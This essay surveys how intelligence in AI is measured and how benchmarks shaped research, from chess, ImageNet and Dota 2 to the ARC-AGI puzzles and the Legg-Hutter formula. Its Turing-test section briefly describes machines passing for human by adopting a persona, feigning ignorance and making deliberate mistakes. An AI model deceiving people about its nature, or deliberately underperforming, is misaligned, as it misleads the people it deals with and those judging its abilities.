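# Choosing and Using Measures of Intelligence to Guide Progress Toward Human-Like AI

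## What a measure of intelligence is for

A measure of intelligence is a procedure that turns what a person or machine does into a result that others can compare. Psychologists have built such measures since the early twentieth century. AI researchers, who are trying to build something intelligent, also need them to tell whether this year's system is closer to that goal than last year's. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) argued that deliberate progress toward more intelligent and more human-like machines depends on "following an appropriate feedback signal". By this he meant a definition of intelligence and an accompanying test that let researchers compare two systems with each other and with people.

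A feedback signal is a measurement used to decide what to change next. A thermometer on a wall only gives a reading, but one wired to the boiler also controls the heating, so its position matters a good deal. If it hangs in a cold draught, the boiler will overheat the rest of the house, even though every part works as designed.

In 2019 AI had precise measures for narrow tasks but no accepted measure of intelligence, and Chollet suspected that this was why its successes had stayed narrow. Many definitions of intelligence already existed. He cites a 2007 survey by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter that condensed about 70 of them into one sentence, and a 1986 exercise in which two dozen prominent psychologists all gave somewhat different answers. But a definition that helps people agree on what a word means may not help researchers decide which of two programs to keep working on. Chollet wanted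 a definition precise enough to measure, one that would also help researchers identify promising approaches that have no immediate use and that they would otherwise drop.

Companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the breadth of human abilities, choose a signal of progress when they define the term. OpenAI's definition refers to outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", and Google's refers to matching them at most cognitive tasks. Fletcher and Khan (2026) argue in *Pathways to AGI* that a company's definition affects what observers measure and what the company prioritizes. They also mention leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. That figure mostly reflects sales, so a laboratory that used it to guide research would find out very little about whether its models can learn.

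### Three places where a signal acts

Signals act during training, during development and across a whole field. The Tiny Recursive Model, a program for solving puzzles, has been subject to all three. The puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which Chollet published in 2019 and which is now called ARC-AGI-1; a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and produce the missing "after" grid for a new case in at most two attempts. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) presented the model, a neural network with seven million adjustable numbers, which is very small by current standards. It drafts an answer and then revises it over up to 16 steps.

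In training, the signal changes the program itself. The training procedure compares the program's grid with the correct one, computes a number for the size of the error, called the loss, and adjusts the network's settings slightly to reduce it. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) described a cruder version, in which a reward makes a machine more likely to repeat what it just did and a punishment makes it less likely. He noted that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A complete correct grid provides far more information than a single reward or punishment.

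During development, researchers use the signal to decide what to do next. Jolicoeur-Martineau started from the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which used two networks and 27 million parameters. Her single, smaller network scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2 and generalised better than the earlier model, which is a good reason to keep the simpler design. Turing compared this process to evolution, with an experimenter trying one learning machine after another and his judgment acting as natural selection. He thought this should be faster than evolution because the experimenter can trace a weakness to its cause.

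It is hard to tell from a single score what produced it, though. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) cites earlier analyses in which much of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's performance came from altered copies of the training puzzles and from correction at many intermediate steps. The Tiny Recursive Model relies on both, and it also pools several answers at test time. A developer who credits its 45% score to repeated revision alone may keep the wrong part of the design.

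A measure of intelligence changes what people across the field choose to work on. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that a public competition built around ARC-AGI-2 drew 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries, and that the number of papers submitted rose from 47 to 90 in a year. Jolicoeur-Martineau's paper won the $50,000 first prize for papers. Four leading laboratories (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI) published their models' scores on the puzzles. Methods also converged. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), all the top systems of 2025 relied on loops that generate an answer, check it and correct it. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score then rose from 24.03% to 91.25% within a year.

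That much movement toward one target would have happened whether or not the target was a good one. Chollet counts goal definitions and benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) among the strongest drivers of scientific progress, so his demand for an appropriate signal matters most for the field as a whole. A badly chosen loss spoils one model, and its developer may notice, but a bad shared target can take up years of work by people who had no part in choosing it.

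### Skill, ability and generalisation

The most obvious candidate for the signal to track is skill, meaning how well a system performs a particular task at a given time. Someone who makes a perfect omelette has a skill. Someone who can walk into a market abroad and make dinner from whatever is on sale has an ability, a general capacity that lets a person or a system do well on unfamiliar tasks. We can observe skill directly in a single dish, but we have to infer ability from many dinners.

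We can often infer a person's general ability from their skill at a task. Chollet observes that no one is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, and the capacity to learn chess is useful for other things too. A machine may have acquired its skill at chess in a very different way. To draw any conclusion from that skill, we need to know the machine's priors, which are the knowledge and abilities it has before it starts the task, and its experience, which is the relevant new information it receives while learning.

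Suppose two students get the same mark in an Italian exam. One grew up speaking Spanish and took lessons for three years, while the other grew up speaking Japanese and took lessons for six months. Hardly anyone would conclude that they are equally good at learning languages, because the first student had a more helpful prior (Spanish) and more experience (the lessons).

Chollet's central objection to measuring skill alone is that developers can produce it through priors, by writing the solution into the program, or through experience, by supplying so much data that little remains to work out. His example is a lookup table that stores situations with the right response to each and handles a new situation by using the response to its nearest neighbour. Given unlimited examples, such a table can master any video game, but it will be useless at the next one. *ARC-AGI Series*, from ARC Prize,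 the foundation that now runs the puzzles, adds that when a system has task knowledge that people lack, its score measures how clever its developer was. Chollet therefore proposed measuring skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much skill at new tasks a system gains from a given amount of priors and experience.

New tasks can be new to very different degrees. Chollet calls the handling of situations unlike those met before generalisation, and he grades it:

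- Local generalisation copes with fresh cases of a familiar task. A ticket machine that accepts a crumpled banknote it has never scanned before is doing this.
- Broad generalisation covers a whole family of related tasks, including situations the designers did not foresee, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen.
- Extreme generalisation reaches tasks that share only abstract features with anything before. A farmer who retrains as a bookkeeper manages it.

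It also matters whether the situation is new to the system's developer. If an engineer studies a puzzle and writes its solution into a program, the puzzle is new to the program on test day even though the engineer has already solved it. Chollet therefore distinguishes situations that are new to the system from those that are new to both the system and its developer. Only the second kind ensures that no human worked out the answer in advance.

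In 2019 he judged that even the most advanced AI systems arguably fell short of broad generalisation, and that only living things showed the extreme kind. That judgment is now dated. ARC-AGI-3, the newest set, consists of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player must discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in 2026, on 96% of levels, the model needed fewer actions than the median person who finished the level, in a set-up that preserved its reasoning from one move to the next. This requires much more generalisation than handling crumpled banknotes. It is harder to say whether it is more than broad generalisation, because the games share one format and have fixed rules and definite endings. ARC Prize does not call the model AGI.

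### What psychologists ask of a test

Psychologists were inferring abilities from performance long before there were computers to test. In the early 1900s, Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon developed the first intelligence test as a formal way to distinguish children with mental disabilities from children with behaviour problems. Around the same time, Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one test tended to do well on others that seemed unrelated. He proposed a single general factor, *g*, to explain the correlation. Chollet compares *g* to physical fitness. People's results in running, swimming and sit-ups would also correlate, and "fitness" is a reasonable name for that pattern, but a fit person could not necessarily do every physical task.

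Raymond Cattell later distinguished fluid intelligence, the capacity to reason through an unfamiliar problem, from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skill a person has accumulated. A vocabulary test draws mostly on crystallised intelligence, while Chollet's grid puzzles are meant to test fluid intelligence.

All of these, including *g* and fluid intelligence, are constructs that no one observes directly, so psychologists hold tests of them to explicit standards. Of these standards, reliability and construct validity matter most for a feedback signal. Reliability means low measurement error, so the same test-taker gets about the same result again. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A bathroom scale that shows the same weight every time is reliable, but it has poor construct validity as a measure of fitness.

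An unreliable test and an invalid one mislead a developer in different ways. If the test is unreliable, she may keep a change that scored higher by luck, but she can guard against this by running the test again. If the test is invalid, the gain in score is real and will appear on every rerun, but the system is no better at what she wanted to improve.

Validity also depends on who or what takes the test. Intelligence tests for people are designed for takers who have not practised the tasks, but a software developer can read the tasks beforehand. In the 1960s, Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric analogies of the kind found in intelligence tests. In Chollet's view, the programmer had solved them, not the program. Evidence that a puzzle measures reasoning in schoolchildren therefore does not show that it measures reasoning in software.

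Human intelligence testing is also disputed. Fletcher and Khan recall that early IQ tests favoured certain kinds of knowledge and that people used the results for political ends, and they consider any single number a poor stand-in for the variety of human competence. Chollet would borrow the standards of human testing and its practice of using many unfamiliar tasks, but not the psychologists' exact list of abilities or their tests of crystallised knowledge.

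### The imitation game

The best-known test of machine intelligence comes from Turing's 1950 paper. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden man and a hidden woman and tries to tell which is which. A machine then takes the place of one of them, and the test is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Turing proposed this to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too vague to discuss. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes of questioning.

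Chollet considers the imitation game useless as a driver of progress, and in practice a distraction. He argues that it avoids defining intelligence and leaves that task to unreliable judges who have neither a clear definition nor a procedure. He adds that Turing meant it largely as a device in a philosophical argument. That reading is open to question, because Turing wrote of waiting until the end of the century and "then doing the experiment", and asked what steps to take in the meantime. But the signals he suggested for those steps were rewards, punishments and the experimenter's judgment, and he did not propose building the machine by playing the game repeatedly.

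*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports 1,023 five-minute games in which each interrogator talked to a person and a machine at once. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was judged to be the human 73% of the time when instructed to act as a shy 19-year-old who uses slang and doesn't know much about the world, but only 36% of the time with minimal instructions. A developer who used this score as a feedback signal would have doubled it by changing the instructions, without making the model any more capable. Not knowing something was also one of the better clues that a participant was human, so the game rewards a machine for hiding what it knows. Turing expected a machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, and in his sample dialogue the answer to a sum comes after thirty seconds and is wrong by 100.

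The judges rarely looked for intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, passed for human 23% of the time.

Turing test results also vary between studies. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, followed Turing's instructions as closely as they could, and only one participant misidentified the language model. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports 17 correct identifications, 16 incorrect and 3 undecided in 36 games played in Finnish, about what guessing would produce. The models, judges and rules all differed, so the disagreement does not prove the test unreliable, but it leaves developers unsure what a pass means.

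The Turing test still has merits. Turing liked that its questions can cover almost any field of human activity while excluding appearance and physical strength. The test also compares machines directly with people, as Chollet requires of a signal for guiding progress. Jones and Bergen point out that it is flexible and adversarial, while most benchmarks are narrow and fixed. An interrogator can probe any weakness, and the machine can't prepare by memorising a set of answers. They also doubt that simple tricks fully explain success, because the machine has to seem more human than an actual person in the same conversation. They conclude that the test measures humanlikeness, and in particular whether a machine can stand in for someone without the other party noticing. That is useful to know when the concern is fraud or deception, but it is a poor guide to building a machine that learns.

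### The order of work

Developing a better measure of intelligence takes six steps, which are easier in the order given here. The first is to choose what to measure, considering how earlier choices affected research. Efficiency at learning, a profile of human abilities and the length of job a system can finish are all candidates, and they reward different things. The second step is to decide what would make a comparison between people and machines fair, given how differently they acquire skills. The third is to build tasks that neither the system nor its developers could prepare for. Scoring these tasks, the fourth step, requires fixed conditions for the machine and a human baseline, meaning the measured performance of a described group of people on the same tasks. The fifth step is to check whether the scores predict anything beyond the test. The last is to protect the measure once people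 start to optimise it, since a proxy tends to become less informative when it becomes a target (Goodhart's law).

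## How past measures shaped AI research

### Chess

Chess was an early measure of machine intelligence, and for decades the best known. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote one of the early chess programs, suggested in 1958 that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. In 1973 Newell listed what the game involves, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, such as learning from books. Human players do use these abilities, so it seemed that a program could beat them only if it had the same abilities, and that its programmers would have learned how to build them.

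A chess result shows only who won. From 1970, programs competed in annual tournaments that allowed any method, and tree search worked best. In tree search, the program lists every legal move, then every reply to each, and so on to a fixed depth. It scores the final positions with a formula based on factors such as the pieces left and the king's safety. Then it works backwards, assuming that each side always picks its best move. With about 35 legal moves in a typical position, looking six moves ahead (three by each side) produces 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, final positions. Alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that cannot affect the choice, reduces this at best to about twice the square root, or some 86,000. A faster computer could therefore look further ahead and win more games without any new idea about planning or learning.

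Nathan Ensmenger, a historian of computing, argued in 2012 that computer chess came to favour tree search because of how programs were compared. Tournaments gave programmers an easy, public way to compare their work, and tree search improved with each new computer. Strong human players consider only a few promising moves, but programs that tried to imitate them tended to lose. Researchers who wanted to understand how grandmasters manage with so little calculation did not have much to show at tournaments.

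In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. It examined about 200 million positions a second on chips that IBM had designed only for chess. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", complained that year that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing, which he wrote would have produced some science but mainly very fast flies.

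McCarthy thought chess was a good subject for experiments, but he objected to the competition. He believed that the programs substituted huge amounts of computation for understanding, and that with better understanding they could play equally well with far less computation. A tournament that penalized programs for each position they examined would have rewarded progress on that problem. Instead, researchers learned mainly that a machine can play chess better than any person without the general abilities that people bring to the game, which was useful to know but not what Newell had hoped to find out.

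### Shared tests of speech and language

Government officials introduced a different kind of measure because they wanted to know what they were paying for. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace modern benchmarking to this change. Their history of AI research up to 2021 draws on interviews with researchers, policy makers and executives, as well as archives and computational analysis. Until the late 1980s, they write, American government funders gave the field large grants with little oversight. Rival camps pursued incompatible theories of thinking and had no agreed way to settle their disputes. When projects fell short of what researchers had promised, funders withdrew their money.

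DARPA, the US defence research agency, then began giving the speech-recognition groups it funded the same recordings to train on, and the government's standards laboratory scored every group's system on recordings that were not in the training set. The usual score was the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "recognise speech" and the system writes "wreck a nice beach", it gets two words wrong and adds two, for an error rate of 200%.

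This score did not depend on whether a system used a theory of language. Statistical systems did better on it than systems built on rules that experts had written by hand. The statistical systems estimated from recordings how probable each sequence of sounds and words was, then chose the most probable transcript. DARPA soon sponsored similar tests for extracting facts from written messages. According to Koch and Peterson, benchmarking let researchers set their theoretical disputes aside, and people trained in probability and statistics entered the field.

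Unlike the chess tournaments, these tests measured roughly what their sponsor wanted. DARPA needed accurate transcripts, whether or not a low error rate meant the machine was intelligent. Koch and Peterson argue that AI made its most dramatic progress after it let outsiders set its agenda, and largely because it did. They contrast this "formal" evaluation with the "organic" evaluation usual in science, where colleagues decide over several years whether a result is sound, elegant, explainable or efficient. Formal evaluation is quicker and settles more arguments, but it does so by ignoring nearly all of those values except accuracy.

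### ImageNet

By the 2000s, many computer vision researchers typically chose by hand which features of an image a program should look for, such as edges at certain angles, and then trained a fairly simple classifier on those features. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues suspected that the field also needed far more examples. In 2009 they published ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and from 2010 they ran a yearly contest with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and its error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong.

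In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a deep neural network in the ImageNet image-recognition contest. The network learned its own features from photographs by adjusting about 60 million numbers, and they trained it on two graphics cards made for video games. Its error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. The gap was hard to ignore because researchers across the field used the same test, and within a few years neural networks had replaced hand-chosen features almost everywhere in computer vision.

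Researchers learned more from the ImageNet contest than from Deep Blue, because networks trained on ImageNet turned out to be good starting points for other visual tasks, from medical scans to satellite pictures. But the contest did not reward human-like vision. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed people and networks pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People mostly saw a cat, while networks trained on ImageNet mostly labeled the picture "elephant". Texture is a good enough clue for labeling ordinary photographs, so the contest's error rate gave developers no reason to prefer networks that used shape.

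### Dota 2

OpenAI chose the video game Dota 2 because it seemed closer to real life than chess. Two teams of five play for about 45 minutes, see only part of the map and have to plan and cooperate. Its system, OpenAI Five, learned by playing against copies of itself, and training made it more likely to choose moves that tended to lead to a win. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, OG, in two straight games.

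The match result did not account for how much the program had practised or how few of the game's characters it could play. By then it had played the equivalent of 45,000 years. A professional who had practised eight hours a day for ten years would have about three and a third years of playing time, so the program had some 13,500 times as much experience. It could play only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters, and the champions had to choose from the same 17.

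OpenAI then let the public play against the system for four days. It won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games, losing 42 games to 29 teams. In his 2019 paper, Chollet took these losses to ordinary players as evidence that the system coped badly with situations outside its training. But the losses were few, and they reveal less than the difference in how the system and its opponents learned. Human players could work out a new strategy over a weekend and come back with it, while OpenAI Five did not learn from the games it lost.

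OpenAI had mainly wanted to find out whether a known training method would work on a much harder problem with enough computing power, and it did. The method also carried over to a new problem when the company's engineers used the same training software to teach a robotic hand to turn a block. But the trained player could not even play an eighteenth character without more training. A contest may yield a general tool for developers and a very narrow machine at the same time, so anyone who judges a measure by its effects on research has to assess the two separately.

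### Program search and the first ARC competition

With this history in mind, Chollet designed his grid puzzles to reward learning from a few examples. By 2024 the organisers of ARC Prize also wanted to change what researchers worked on, and they described that year's competition as an experiment to test whether AGI needs new ideas. Seven years of results are now available from the systems entrants built in response.

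The winning entry in the first competition, in 2020, used program search with a small, handwritten set of grid operations, such as rotating a shape, recolouring it or cropping the picture. For each puzzle, the program tried combinations of these operations until it found a sequence that turned every example input into its output, then applied that sequence to the test grid. The number of possible sequences grows very fast with their length. With 100 operations, there are 100 million sequences of four.

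That entry solved 20% of the hidden puzzles. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that no entry based on deep learning got above 1%, and that GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of the time, scored zero on the public puzzles. So a measure intended to reward learning at first favoured fast search through possibilities that a human programmer had laid out beforehand, much as chess had.

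Chollet and colleagues later found that the 2020 entries had together solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, all by some form of brute-force search. They concluded that a large part of the set was not useful for measuring progress towards AGI. The best score rose only from 20% to 33% over the next few years, which the organisers attribute, in the same report, to a lack of progress towards AGI while the field focused on making models larger. That explanation assumes that the puzzles measure progress towards AGI, which the 49% result puts in doubt. It is just as possible that few people were trying, since the three competitions before 2024 offered between $20,000 and $100,000 each and most researchers were working on other things.

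### Training at test time

In 2024 the organisers offered $600,000 to the first team to reach 85%. None of the 1,430 teams that entered did, but the best score rose from 33% to 55.5%, largely through test-time training. An ordinary language model stays fixed after training, even when a question is unfamiliar. With test-time training, the solver takes the few example pairs in a new puzzle, makes extra copies by rotating them or swapping their colours, and briefly trains the model on them. The resulting temporary model, adjusted to that one puzzle, then predicts the missing grid directly.

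According to Chollet and colleagues, no system of this direct kind scored above 11% with a fixed model, so adjusting the model clearly mattered. The adjustment also looks like what Chollet had asked for, since the system learns a skill during the test from a handful of examples. However, teams had already trained the models on large numbers of artificial puzzles, and one published collection contained 400,000. After that much practice, a high score shows that a system has learned something, but not how quickly it learned.

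Other entrants used a language model to write programs. Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of short Python programs for each puzzle, kept those that worked best on the examples, and had the model repair the promising failures. He reached 42% on the public puzzles. Program-writing and direct prediction solved rather different puzzles. Each approach alone solved about 40%, and the leading teams combined them.

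Startups as well as hobbyists changed direction to work on the puzzles. Chollet and colleagues were surprised that startups would do so, and know of at least seven organisations with more than $1 million in funding that set out to solve the puzzles. The team with the highest score, MindsAI, gave up its claim to a prize by declining to publish its method, but other teams had heard of its basic idea and built their own versions.

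### Refinement loops and the winner of 2025

For 2025 the organisers switched to the harder ARC-AGI-2, so the scores start again from a lower level. ARC Prize (2025) called it the year of the refinement loop, a procedure that produces a candidate solution, checks it against the examples and uses the result to produce a better one. The loop provides feedback at the smallest scale, within a single puzzle. Jeremy Berman's solver evolved its candidates this way, first as Python programs and later as plain English instructions. *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* reports that it scored 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, when the previous best was 25%.

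Loops can be expensive. A company called Poetiq built one around Google's Gemini 3 Pro and raised its score from 31% to 54%, but the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. At the other extreme, Isaac Liao's CompressARC has only 76,000 adjustable numbers and no prior training. For each puzzle, it starts from random settings and looks for the most compact description of that puzzle, which takes about 20 minutes on a single graphics card. It solved 20% of the puzzles on ARC-AGI-1. Of all these systems, it comes closest to learning only from the examples, and ARC Prize gave it third prize for papers.

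NVARC, a team from the chip maker NVIDIA, won the contest itself with a score of 24.03%, using a different approach. According to Chollet and colleagues, its entry built on the 2024 winner's test-time training and made heavy use of artificial puzzles, though it also included parts based on the Tiny Recursive Model. NVIDIA explains that elaborate reasoning was too slow for the contest's time limit, so the team did the reasoning beforehand, used it to generate a large and varied supply of puzzles, and trained small, fast models on them.

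The organisers limited the resources an entry could use during the test but not during preparation, so a team that wanted to win was right to focus on preparation. Chollet wanted a measure of intelligence to take preparation into account, but the rules he helped write made it the easiest way to gain points.

### The first Grand Prize

On 4 December 2026 the organisers announced that four teams had passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2. FinanzNachrichten's *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), the winning team's press release, reports that Yi-Chia Chen of the Fields Model Initiative, a non-profit group in Vienna, placed first among 3,543 teams with a score of 91.25%. Her system used open-source AI and ran without internet access. Faisal credits the year's gains to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, which suggests that the gains came more from developing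 the methods of 2020 and 2024 than from breaking with them. Smaller models had also improved, and one with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

Commercial models had reached that level a little earlier. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in mid-November and 93.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. These general-purpose models run on their makers' servers and are not subject to the contest's computing limits.

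The same thing had happened in December 2024, when Berman led the public table for ARC-AGI-1 with 53.6%. He recalls that two weeks later an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% at $200 per puzzle. o3 belonged to a new class of models that reason at length before they answer, and these models were also improving at mathematics and programming. In both years, scores on the puzzles were a quick and useful sign that AI had changed, but it is much harder to show that the puzzles caused the change.

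The case that the competitions influenced research is stronger for open work. Entrants had to publish their code to win, and later teams built directly on what earlier winners released. Faisal reports that submissions to the paper track rose from 90 in 2025 to 708 in 2026. Many of these people would presumably have worked on something else without the prize.

ARC Prize also concluded that the AI systems of 2025 could reliably automate a task if the underlying model already knew the subject well and there was a way to check the answers. The organisers found this strange because they believed human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in the same way. Psychologists might not go quite so far, since people also reason better about familiar things. Still, the observation concerns how these systems work and not only how high they scored, and no earlier contest had produced one as specific.

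### Have benchmarks narrowed the field?

A few cases may not be representative, but two studies look at AI research more broadly. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, a 2021 study by Bernard Koch, Emily Denton and colleagues, used records from the website Papers With Code to track which datasets researchers used between 2015 and 2020. Within research communities, work concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets, and researchers often borrowed datasets that others had built for a different task. More than half of the 43,140 recorded uses involved datasets from just twelve institutions. A small number of organisations therefore determined, often unintentionally, what much of the field would try to improve.

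Koch and Peterson also claim that researchers had fewer ideas, which concentration on a few datasets does not by itself show. They describe AI research after 2012 as a "monoculture", by analogy with a farm that grows a single very productive crop. They argue that building ever larger neural networks took over at the expense of approaches that people had been exploring in the 2000s. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, lists some of the approaches they identify as displaced. Support vector machines (a type of classifier), boosting (which combines many weak classifiers) and Bayesian networks (which represent causes and effects as probabilities) all faded quickly after about 2014.

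The proposed mechanism depends on career incentives. Researchers who need a new record to publish in a good journal or conference do best by slightly improving the method that holds the current one. Neural networks suited this especially well, because adding data and computing power raised their scores fairly dependably. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, which draws on the same kinds of evidence, adds that large networks also made reviewers rely more on scores, which in turn favoured large networks. Reviewers did so because nobody could easily inspect a large network and judge whether its design was sound.

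### Hardware, data and the defence of benchmarks

Neural networks might have prevailed anyway. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in 2020 that research ideas often succeed because they suit the hardware of the day, an effect she called the hardware lottery. The main ideas behind deep networks were decades old by 2012, but researchers had lacked a cheap way to do the arithmetic until the video-game industry happened to supply one. Hooker's example is a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats, among other things. A year later, another group did the same job with two cores and four graphics cards.

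ImageNet gives some support to this view. The winners in 2010 and 2011 used hand-chosen features and support vector machines. In 2012, a neural network won by eleven points. The kind of photographs and the scoring rule had stayed the same, so the measure alone cannot explain why the winning method changed. Koch and Peterson largely accept this, arguing that deep learning prevailed because it benefited uniquely from large datasets and better computing, not because of any major intellectual advance.

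Still, hardware alone does not determine progress. IBM designed chips for Deep Blue to beat the world chess champion, so in that case the measure shaped the hardware. The 2024 ARC competition offers a rough test of how much computing power alone can do. Entries on its main table could use about $10 of computing, while those on a second table could spend up to $10,000. The best scores were 55.5% and 53.6% respectively. A thousandfold difference in budget made almost no difference to the top scores, and method separated good entries from bad. The comparison is not exact, because the two tables used different sets of hidden puzzles. o3 later beat all of these entries, using a far larger budget per puzzle and a new way of training.

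Most plausibly, hardware and data determined which methods could work, and benchmarks determined how quickly researchers learned that a method worked and how many switched to it. ImageNet let anyone check how well neural networks recognised photographs, which might otherwise have been argued over for a long time, but it did not make the networks good at the task. This speed also helps explain why the alternatives faded so fast, because a method that was behind in 2014 had little time to catch up before students and funding moved elsewhere.

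Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book defending benchmarks, starts from a different worry, that researchers who repeatedly consult a test set will end up fitting their systems to its quirks. Statisticians therefore advise locking the test set away, but machine-learning researchers put theirs on the internet and competed over them for years. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, presents Hardt's argument and calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". They worked even though, by the textbook, they should have failed.

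Part of his explanation is that rankings carry over to new test data better than scores do. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected a new test set for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran existing classifiers on it. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the classifiers ranked in nearly the same order as before. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to the classifiers' trouble with slightly harder photographs, rather than to years of competition over one test set.

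The ranking of image classifiers held on Recht's new photographs, which helps anyone choosing between two classifiers and answers the charge that leaderboards reward mere luck. The result bears less on Chollet's complaint, because the new photographs came from the same source as the old ones and had the same 1,000 categories, so the ranking held for more of the same task. Deep Blue's ranking would have held up in the same way, since Deep Blue would presumably have beaten other grandmasters too.

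## Two formal definitions of intelligence

A researcher who wants to rank Deep Blue below a weaker chess program that can learn other games has to measure something other than chess wins. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring success in every environment that a computer could simulate. Chollet's 2019 definition measures how much new skill a system gains from the information it has. Both definitions have formulas that rest on the same idea of complexity.

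### Complexity as program length

The algorithmic complexity, or Kolmogorov complexity, of an object is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a trillion bits, because the shortest program that produces it would have to contain more or less the whole record.

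A relative version is the length of the shortest program that produces one object when given another as input. Someone who already has a recipe for leek soup needs one more line to make leek and potato soup, but several more pages to make a wedding cake. Chollet's formula uses this relative version throughout.

Nobody can calculate algorithmic complexity in general. To be sure that a program is the shortest one that prints a given output, you would have to run every shorter program and check its output. Some of them run forever, and no procedure can always tell which.

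Program length also depends on the programming language. Theorists therefore choose a reference machine, an idealised computer that determines what each string of bits does when run as a program. On a machine with a built-in command for chess, chess would have very low complexity. Any reference machine can imitate any other using a translator program, so changing machines adds at most the translator's length to an object's complexity. A translator of a few hundred bits hardly matters for an object of a trillion bits, but it matters a great deal for an object of ten bits.

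### Success across all environments

Legg and Hutter define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up, keeping both coins if it is right. The agent should always guess one if the coins are fair. A better agent also keeps count of the results and changes its guess if the coins turn out to be biased.

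Their formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent.
- μ (mu) is an environment. The sum (Σ) runs over every environment whose behaviour a program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the algorithmic complexity of the environment.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
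- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because a fixed total cannot be divided equally among infinitely many environments. They gave simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k runs from 1 to 4, and it gives 58 when k is 5. An intelligence test that marks 58 as wrong rewards a preference for simple explanations, and Legg and Hutter wanted their weights to do the same.

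Deep Blue would score very low on this measure. It earns a high reward at chess, but it can do nothing else, and chess is complex enough to have a small weight. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very basic learner that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times in ten, the learner repeats whatever has worked best, and otherwise it acts at random. It would play chess badly, but it would score higher than Deep Blue because it would gain some advantage in almost every environment that has a regularity to exploit.

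AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, is at the top of the scale. It considers every environment consistent with what has happened so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI because it relies on complexity values that are impossible to calculate.

To see how the weights work, suppose there are only two environments, a maze with a complexity of 3 and a card game with a complexity of 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Agent X earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.1 in the card game, while agent Y earns 0.5 and 0.9. X scores 0.9/8 + 0.1/32, or 0.116, and Y scores 0.091. Y earns more total reward, but X scores higher because the maze has four times the weight of the card game.

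### The choice of reference machine

On another reference machine, the card game might have a complexity of 3 and the maze a complexity of 5. Y then leads 0.128 to 0.041. Changing each environment's complexity by two bits reverses the ranking, even though the agents are the same.

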